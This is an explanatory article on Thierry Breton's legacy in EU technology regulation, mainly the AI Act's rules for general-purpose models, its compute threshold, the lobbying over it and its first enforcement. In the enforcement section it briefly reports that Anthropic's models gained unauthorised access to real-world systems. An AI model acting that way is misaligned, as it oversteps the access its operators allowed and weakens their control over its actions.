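# Assessments of Thierry Breton's legacy in AI and technology regulation

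## Breton's office and the laws he proposed

Thierry Breton (born 1955) is a French business executive and politician who served as European commissioner for the internal market from 1 December 2019 to 16 September 2024. He trained as an engineer, ran the telephone company France Télécom from 2002 to 2005, served as France's finance minister until 2007 and then headed the IT company Atos for a decade. President Emmanuel Macron then nominated him as commissioner. His department prepared two of the European Union's best-known technology laws: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. Assessments of his legacy in technology focus mainly on those laws and how much of their content was his doing.

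The laws Breton proposed were part of a wide portfolio. Kroet and Armangau also recall his work on critical raw materials, space, telecoms and the production of COVID-19 vaccines in *European Commissioner Thierry Breton's seven most memorable moments*.

### What a commissioner can decide

The European Commission proposes laws for the EU's 27 member states and enforces some of them. Its members, one from each state, form the College of Commissioners. ABC News, in *A French member of the European Commission resigns*, likened their portfolios to those of government ministers, but a commissioner has less freedom than a minister in many national systems. Breton could direct the officials who drafted a proposal, press for it inside the Commission and speak for it in public. Only the College as a whole could adopt it, by majority if it came to a vote, after the other departments had commented on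 the draft. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen throughout Breton's term, assigns the portfolios and can reassign them.

An adopted proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Each works out its own position, often with hundreds of amendments. Negotiators for both then settle the final text with the Commission in closed talks called a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council must each approve that text. Approval in the Council normally takes at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so four or more states with over 35% of the population can block a law. The Commission has no vote at this stage, but it has influence because its officials supply compromise wording and it can alter its own proposal during the talks.

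Breton shared responsibility for the AI Act with several other people. Margrethe Vestager, a Danish executive vice-president of the Commission, oversaw digital policy as a whole and presented the proposal with him in April 2021. Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer in the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, led the drafting. Parliament's lead negotiators were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Spain negotiated for the Council in the second half of 2023 because it held the six-month presidency.

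### The AI Act from proposal to deal

The proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use, and that scheme still makes up most of the law. The law bans a few practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. It allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. Users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other AI systems are free of requirements. When the Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

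A model such as GPT-4 is hard to fit into this kind of scheme because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack. The April 2021 text did not directly address such models, as the lawyer Innocenzo Genna pointed out in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the legislative work was well under way, and lawmakers then had to decide how to treat these models. Some in the debate wanted to regulate only finished products, while others wanted to cover the whole production chain and compared the underlying models to the wholesale components of a telecoms network.

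The Council settled its position within a week of ChatGPT's release. It chose a light framework for "general purpose AI systems" and left the Commission to work out the details later. Parliament voted in June 2023, after half a year of public excitement about chatbots, and went much further. It wanted the developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce risks before release, meet standards for their training data and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The two bodies used different legal definitions, which, Genna observed, made it hard to tell how far apart their positions were.

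In November 2023, with the trilogue near its end, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper against Parliament's approach. Genna, who mentions France and Germany but not Italy, says they wanted a single category of foundation model, with companies regulating themselves. The French government in particular feared that binding duties would hold back European model developers. Parliament insisted on binding duties, with some support from the Commission. The Commission then offered a graduated system, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that carry systemic risk. Genna thinks the Commission probably borrowed the idea from the DSA, which already treated the largest platforms more strictly.

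The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and ended late on 8 December, after 37 hours of talks according to Breton's statement that night, *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). The agreement kept the graduated system. Breton also announced that the new AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, would be part of his services. Several governments remained unhappy with the rules on models, and some discussed reopening the negotiations but dropped the idea. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament followed on 13 March.

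### The rules for AI models

The final law dropped "foundation model" in favour of "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains four duties for every company that provides one:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request;
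- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models need not meet the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

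The Act's category "model with systemic risk" covers the most powerful general-purpose models, roughly what others call frontier models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Genna found this definition close to a tautology. In practice, classification depends mostly on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

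Engineers often estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes out at

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

and so lands just above the line. In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

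A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and may challenge the presumption by arguing that the model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and may consider criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate, according to the European Commission. It must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. In late 2024 the Commission had counted only a handful of companies in the category.

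*Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, places further obligations on providers of these models. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The systemic risks listed in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

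The Act states these duties in general terms and does not specify how much testing is enough. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that do not follow it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

A company that breaks the rules on models, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* also allows fines for withholding information or refusing access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *CHAPTER XII*, on the law firm Hannes Snellman's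 site, lists a higher ceiling of €35 million or 7% of turnover for the banned uses of AI.

Companies' duties on AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office collected information and held talks that the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office intends to keep using these talks first. If they fail, it can now demand documents, examine a model, order measures against a risk, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn from the European market. These powers apply regardless of a company's nationality, and Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that they cover both OpenAI and Anthropic.

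The digital omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital laws, did not change the classification of models, the compute threshold, or the duties and fines for models (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. The long delays apply to high-risk uses.

| Part of the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the omnibus |
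|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; one new ban, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement and fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
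| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus did change some provisions related to the model rules. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could formally approve a code of practice, making it valid throughout the EU. Under the new wording, it only has to assess the codes and publish the result. The AI Office, however, gained sole authority over most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with the right to inspect business premises.

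### The Digital Services Act

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, with Breton and Vestager again presenting the proposal, and the law took effect in stages between 2022 and 2024. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws. It requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, to give reasons when they remove a post and to offer a way to appeal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess each year the systemic risks that their services create, for instance to elections or to children, and take steps to reduce them. They must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these largest services itself and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It opened its first formal investigation under the law in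 December 2023, into Elon Musk's network X. Two years later, the United States barred Breton from entry over the DSA.

### Resignation

Breton had expected a second term, and France had nominated him. On 16 September 2024, a day before von der Leyen was due to present her new team, he resigned with immediate effect and posted his resignation letter on X. He accused von der Leyen of asking France to withdraw his name, for "personal reasons" she had never discussed with him, and offering France a more influential portfolio in return. He called this "further testimony to questionable governance". The account of this offer is his own. A Commission spokeswoman declined to comment on the criticism but said von der Leyen had accepted the resignation, ABC News reported.

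Breton and von der Leyen had been at odds in public for months. In March 2024 he questioned on X whether her own party believed in her as a candidate. In April, as Kroet and Armangau recount, he led opposition within the Commission to her choice of a German party colleague as envoy for small businesses, and the nominee withdrew. In August he sent Musk a public warning about the DSA without coordinating it with his colleagues.

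Macron nominated his foreign minister, Stéphane Séjourné, within hours. Vestager managed Breton's portfolio until the new Commission took office on 1 December 2024. Von der Leyen then divided it, giving industry and the internal market to Séjourné and digital policy, including the AI Office, to Henna Virkkunen of Finland. Virkkunen was therefore in charge when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

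## Did Breton secure binding rules for the most powerful AI models?

Breton helped keep binding rules for the most powerful AI models in the AI Act when France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation instead. Parliament, not Breton, had first demanded those rules, and negotiators were already discussing separate tiers before the Commission proposed its own version in November 2023. His influence on the code of practice, which now spells out the rules, was mostly indirect, because independent experts wrote it after he had resigned.

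### His stand against self-regulation

France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) called this "mandatory self-regulation".

Breton criticised the companies behind the idea that same month, in an interview with the French business newspaper *La Tribune*. He said it was normal for Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that builds its own models, to lobby, but that "it is defending its business today, and not the general interest". He said OpenAI was defending its own interests too, and asked everyone lobbying in France whose interests they served. A French deputy read these remarks back to him at a 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026).

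The remarks lost him goodwill in France, since Macron, who had nominated him, backed Mistral. HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a company blog post that retells press coverage, describes confusion among French AI firms after Breton repeated the criticism at a *La Tribune* event in Marseille. One firm's public affairs manager had assumed that he supported their cause. In *The fight for the AI Act* (2023), Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the AI4People Institute, which works on AI ethics, praised Breton for having "clearly and courageously" denounced the three governments' positions. He also praised Parliament for defending the common good and wanted its text adopted.

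The Commission's position was more moderate than Breton's language. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described the Commission and the Spanish presidency as favouring two tiers, a position between Parliament's and that of the three governments. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Commission's compromise text kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. The tiers resemble the DSA's, which is part of the case for crediting Breton's department.

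After the final trilogue, Breton called the result "binding but balanced" and contrasted its enforcement with "the many voluntary frameworks around the world". The contrast was fair, because the White House had obtained only voluntary commitments from leading developers that July and the G7 governments had agreed a voluntary code in October. Breton also said that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to talk the Commission out of legislating.

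It is harder to establish how far the Commission's stance was Breton's own, because Vestager outranked him. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Thierry Breton Resigns*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations closely, called Breton "probably the most influential commissioner in the past five years" and said he had sidelined Vestager on digital policy.

### Who put the models into the law

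The Commission's 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models, and Parliament did the most to change that. When its committees agreed their text in May 2023, Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the duties on foundation models perhaps the most significant departure from the Commission's and Council's drafts. According to *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, members had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk, but Parliament later settled for narrower duties.

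The tiers also predate the Commission's compromise, circulated on 19 November 2023. By 17 October the press had reported that negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models". Bareis (2023) attributes the tiered approach to Parliament and the Spanish presidency. Commission officials also attended the October talks, so Genna's guess that the Commission borrowed the approach from the DSA may still be right, but that would not make Breton its author.

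Much was still undecided in late November. On 28 November, the Spanish presidency sent the other governments a compromise text that it described as containing "only very limited obligations" in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The text presumed high-impact capabilities only above 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the threshold in the final law. A model with 100 billion parameters would have reached the draft threshold only after training on about 170 trillion tokens, compared with 17 trillion under the final law. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU could also have qualified.

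The draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final law requires evaluation only for models with systemic risk, but it also requires adversarial testing for them, which the draft did not mention. So in the last ten days the rules became stricter for the largest models and somewhat lighter for the rest. Parliament had pressed for stricter rules throughout, so it is a more likely source of the tightening than Breton, but this is an inference because the talks were closed.

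### What the lobbying achieved

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues that industry won a much weaker law. In *Byte by byte*, published while the trilogue was still under way, it counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. A follow-up (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024) put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%. By either figure, companies had far more access than anyone else, but the figures do not show what officials did with the advice.

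The documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests are better evidence. They are position papers that companies had sent to governments, including a 134-page document in which Meta set its own wording for dozens of provisions beside the three institutions' versions. Microsoft endorsed a focus on the most capable models in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, which suggests that the company had inside knowledge of the talks. The companies' requests can be compared with the law that followed.

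| What companies asked for in 2023 | What the final law contains |
|---|---|
| No special tier for advanced models (Google) | The tier stayed |
| Duties only for the most capable models (Microsoft) | Light duties for all models, heavier ones for the top tier |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Providers must publish a summary of all training content |
| No references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers may test their models themselves |
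| No reporting on environmental impact (Google, Meta) | Providers record energy use in documentation for the authorities, not for the public |

Industry therefore got some of what it asked for, including on the important issue of independent testing, but not all of it. Lobbying may not have been the cause, because governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules.

In its 2024 follow-up, the group argued that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had made the decisive difference by persuading the French and German governments. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect in Breton's department, just over two months after the company was founded. The heads of both companies later said they were content with the law, which Mistral's Arthur Mensch called "perfectly manageable".

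After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, Green members of Parliament asked Breton and Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. The overlap makes the suspicion reasonable but does not confirm it.

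The group wrote that most of Parliament's binding obligations had gone and that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the compute threshold. This overstates the loss in one respect, because the top tier started out very small but grows as developers use more compute. The group blames the companies and the national governments that took up their case, the same opponents Breton named, and does not accuse Breton of weakening the text.

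### Breton's account under oath

Breton described his role on 15 April 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. After the committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, called him the architect of major European regulations, he said he "somewhat" rejected the word. He acknowledged that he had provided the inspiration and impetus and had been "the boss, so to speak", but said a large team had done the work. He added that the College of Commissioners had approved the texts after much discussion, and that legislators had then amended them heavily, rightly in his view.

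He was speaking of all his digital laws together. When he described the AI Act, he talked about social scoring, the data behind medical AI, self-driving vehicles and the labelling of AI-generated content. He did not mention the duties on models with systemic risk, which is odd if he regarded them as a main achievement. His modesty is consistent with the legislative record, but he also had a reason to be modest, because, as he told the deputies, the United States had justified its entry ban by calling him the architect of Europe's rules for the online world.

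Chatelain asked who had lobbied for Mistral. Breton answered that several people had, but he no longer remembered their names. The best known was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded the company and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of another hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Breton also narrowed his old complaint, saying that lobbying was legitimate while the Commission consulted and Parliament drafted amendments but had to stop once the trilogue began. He said he had merely reminded people of that rule.

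### Verdicts of AI safety observers and rights groups

AI safety organisations and rights groups have commented extensively on the AI Act but have rarely mentioned Breton by name. The clearest exception is Mark Brakel, policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, who agreed with Breton in late 2023 and warned that lobbying by Mistral and others could put the profits of a few ahead of benefits for many. This again comes from HyScaler's second-hand account, and Brakel was endorsing one position rather than Breton's five-year record.

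Others also campaigned for binding rules, without focusing on Breton. Fourteen AI specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society, published an appeal in *Le Monde* in November 2023. They argued in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) that giving up an ambitious legal framework would weaken Europe's historic position. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier then under discussion. It criticised developers for warning of great dangers while racing to build more capable models. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a guide for AI safety readers, focuses on Mistral, which it describes as lobbying against the rules and not believing in catastrophic risks.

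Rights groups were more critical of the law. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, thought that even Parliament's version covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". Over a hundred organisations attacked a different provision, which lets companies judge for themselves whether an AI system in a sensitive field is really high-risk. This criticism is the most relevant to Breton, because the Commission had proposed a compromise on that exemption during the trilogue. In March 2024, Access Now and Amnesty International criticised the finished Act mainly for its exceptions for police and migration authorities.

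### The AI Pact and the code of practice

Breton also promoted a voluntary scheme of his own, the AI Pact, which he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in May 2023. Companies that joined would promise to apply parts of the AI Act before it became binding. Corporate Europe Observatory saw this as a return to self-regulation. The Pact only partly resembled the plan Breton opposed that November, since it was meant to cover the time until the law applied, while the three governments wanted codes in place of legal duties. More than 100 companies had signed by the time of the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 7 October 2024* (2024), but their pledges remained unenforceable.

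The code of practice has a firmer legal basis. The Commission's compromise of November 2023 introduced codes as a way for developers to meet their duties, and the final law kept them. This gave the three governments some of what they wanted, but binding duties and fines backed the codes. Breton also left behind the AI Office. Arthur Cox's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the office invited participants to help draft the code in the summer of 2024, while he was still commissioner.

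Drafting of the code began on 30 September 2024, two weeks after Breton resigned. Independent chairs led four working groups with hundreds of participants, according to the European Commission (2024). Bengio, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk, so he was more directly involved in the code than Breton was.

In March 2025 several lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act complained to Virkkunen that the code was being weakened. The third draft had moved some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, to a list that companies could choose to consider. The lawmakers said it was dangerous and undemocratic to narrow the law through a code.

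The finished code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter must examine four specified risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, which partly answers the lawmakers' complaint.

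Before release, the company writes a safety framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and may go ahead only if it decides that the remaining risk is within that limit. It sends the AI Office a report on the model. It also normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find qualified evaluators. The code thus restores some of the outside scrutiny that Microsoft had wanted removed from the law. After release, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and a death linked to the model within ten.

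By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which still binds the company.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the whole approach, comparing limits on a model's inherent risk to limits on an electric motor's, which would produce only useless motors. The analogy works for many ordinary uses, where the danger depends on the product, but less well for a model that can plan a cyberattack, because the model brings that ability to every product built on it.

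### First enforcement in 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the DSA as the closest precedent for enforcing the rules on AI models. Under Breton, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's main duties taking effect.

When Breton left, Bertuzzi expected a milder regulator. He told Hendrix that the Commission might be especially cautious with the AI Act because the Act covered European companies such as Mistral. He also noted that von der Leyen's instructions to Virkkunen mentioned the DSA but not the AI Act.

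Virkkunen nevertheless used the new powers in August 2026, the month they began. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), she said the Commission had demanded information from unnamed developers, including some with the most advanced models. The demands followed a series of cybersecurity incidents at large AI laboratories. OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of a hack involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

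The Commission asked the laboratories how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions follow closely from the duties on systemic risk. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, because many had published little or nothing about their training data. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

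## Did his rules hold back European innovation?

There is little evidence so far that the AI Act has slowed European AI. Europe already trailed the United States when Breton's department proposed the law, many of its requirements are recent or have yet to take effect, and European developers are short of capital and computing power. Critics, few of whom blame Breton himself, have a better case when they call the law complicated and unclear, because even companies that accept most of it say so.

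### The critics' case

Macron made this charge before and after the final deal. In November 2023 he told a start-up event in Paris that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should cover the uses of AI, not the technologies, according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). On 11 December, three days after the deal, he called the rules "not a good idea". He said Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and might regulate things it no longer produced or invented. He also said that Britain would have no such restrictions, and that Europe would have to revisit the law if it lost leading companies because of it.

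French media took Macron's criticism of the EU's AI law as an attack on Breton too, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*. Macron wanted France to lead Europe in AI and had a French company, Mistral, to protect. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* attributes his opposition to parts of the draft to Mistral.

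Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the technical argument. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Mensch compared a language model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. He blamed the law and did not mention Breton.

Mensch's company sells AI models, so a law that covered only their uses would have left the duties with its customers. Many of those customers are small European firms that cannot see how a developer trained or tested a model, so they would struggle to prove that a product built on it is safe. The EU also regulates some components directly. Truck engines, for example, need approval for their emissions before anyone can sell them. Mensch later called the final law manageable.

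On the day Breton resigned, Pieter Levels, a Dutch entrepreneur who sells AI products and builds companies without outside investors, called him "the primary opponent of technological progress in the European Union" in *Thierry Breton resigns after EU AI Act and DSA criticism* (Levels, 2024). Levels blamed him for driving companies to the United States and for an AI Act that had "made it impossible to build an AI startup in Europe". The last claim was an exaggeration, since none of the Act's duties applied yet and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, had launched only the month before.

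France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, reacted very differently that day, saying that entrepreneurs and investors had "greatly appreciated" Breton's efforts to help European technology champions emerge, according to Stieffatre in *EU tech ecosystem in limbo after Thierry Breton's surprise resignation*. It credited the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, but did not mention the AI Act.

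In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, lists nearly 60 signatories, including Mensch and the heads of Airbus, ASML, Philips and Mercedes-Benz. They blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted to postpone both the high-risk rules and the duties on models. They pointed out that the code of practice had not appeared and that guidelines and standards were unfinished. They did not mention Breton, who had left office ten months earlier. The signatories' companies stood to save money from a delay, and General Catalyst, the American investment firm that leads the initiative, has an interest in the growth of AI companies.

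Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company whose co-founder signed the letter, had more specific objections. Its vice-president of corporate affairs, Hugo Weber, said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that the company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". But he complained that nobody could define how much a company must change an AI system to become its "provider" and take on the duties that follow, and that regulators in the 27 member states interpreted the Act differently. Large American companies can afford lawyers to handle these problems more easily than Mirakl can.

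Start-ups and investors had made a similar request days earlier, warning that companies might leave Europe, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Civil society groups replied on 9 July in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which urged the Commission to focus on enforcement. The Commission did not grant a general pause, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported, and the rules for models took effect on schedule that August.

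Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, called the Act "a dog's dinner" at a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026. He said the Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then added rules for generative AI when they should have asked whether they needed a different law. He thought the result could put European companies at a significant disadvantage. Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, one of the companies the Act regulates, until early 2025 and is now a partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that he also called for AI laboratories to meet common standards of transparency, testing and accountability.

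Clegg is right about how the law came about, but his criticism applies more to Parliament and the governments than to Breton, who could not have withdrawn the proposal on his own.

Another investor, the former Vodafone chief Vittorio Colao, said in Turin in October 2026 that the AI Act was well intentioned but "too complicated to implement", and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had been a problem. But he defended the DSA, to which the Italian government he served in had contributed, as "a pillar of digital democracy" (Constantin, 2026, *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*). His view of Breton's legacy would therefore depend on the law in question.

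### Breton's reply

On the night of the deal in December 2023, Breton called the AI Act a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. Vestager told the *Financial Times* that the Act would strengthen innovation by creating "predictability and legal certainty" (ANSA, 2024). When technology executives threatened to leave the EU over the draft, Breton answered that "no companies will do that" because the market was too big, according to Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

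Breton gave his fullest defence of his rules to French deputies in April 2026. He said there was "no innovation without trust" and called people who claim that America innovates while Europe regulates "useful idiots" for the American technology giants. His best example came from another of his laws, the Data Act. A modern car produces data that the driver, manufacturer, insurer and garage may all want. He argued that nobody can safely build a business on that data until the law settles who may use it.

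Breton also argued that his laws helped companies grow across borders. He had chosen regulations, which apply directly in every member state, over directives, which each national parliament must turn into its own law. He attributed the rise of the American giants to their home market of 330 million consumers with one language, and said European founders faced 27 sets of rules and many languages. Without EU law, member states might well have passed their own rules. At the same hearing, the deputy Éric Bothorel complained that they were already drafting their own limits on AI, according to the Assemblée nationale.

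Weber's complaint shows the limits of this argument, because national authorities enforce much of the AI Act and can read the same text differently. Breton's case is stronger for general-purpose models, which the AI Office alone supervises. He offered the deputies no figures to show that the Act had increased trust in AI or helped start-ups. He told them it was too early to measure the effects of his laws, which would also make it too early to call the Act a successful launchpad.

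### Did Europe fall behind because of the Act?

In a December 2023 speech, Macron said that Europe was already far behind China and the United States. The first duties on AI models took effect 20 months later, so the rules cannot have caused the gap he described.

The rules could still have widened the gap, because founders and investors make decisions years ahead. Table.Media's *AI Act could scare off investors* (2023) described private investors in France as hesitant that September because they did not know what the law would mean for the industry. But in December, when the negotiations were at their most uncertain, other investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion, less than a year after it was founded. This shows that a European model developer could raise large sums while expecting regulation, but it does not prove that the law deterred nobody, since companies that were never started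 cannot be counted.

Critics also cite AI products that reached Europe late, but the best-known delays involved other laws. Apple withheld Apple Intelligence from the EU in 2024, citing the DMA. Meta postponed its AI assistant there the same year after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns under the GDPR. Breton shares responsibility for the DMA with Vestager, but the GDPR dates from 2016, before he joined the Commission. Weber feared that European companies would lose access to the latest American models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice within weeks of its publication.

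### Who carries the costs

The heaviest duties on AI models apply to few companies. The usual estimate of training compute, six operations for each parameter and training token, shows where the line runs. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training text needs

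6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

and is above it. With this much text, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The estimate counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many recent models, including several of Mistral's, activate only part of their network at a time. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 and it would stay below the threshold.

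Most start-ups adapt existing models rather than train one from scratch. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Further training on a billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

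| Company | Training compute | Duties as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that adapts the 70-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | Normally none |
| Developer of the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Developer of the 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10^25 | The same, plus risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports |

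The top tier therefore consists mainly of companies that can spend tens of millions of euros on a single training run, and most of these are American or Chinese. Europe's competitors carry most of the burden of the model rules, which weakens the claim that the rules favour them. Smaller developers may lose their advantage over time, because the threshold stays the same while cheaper computing lets them train models that cross it.

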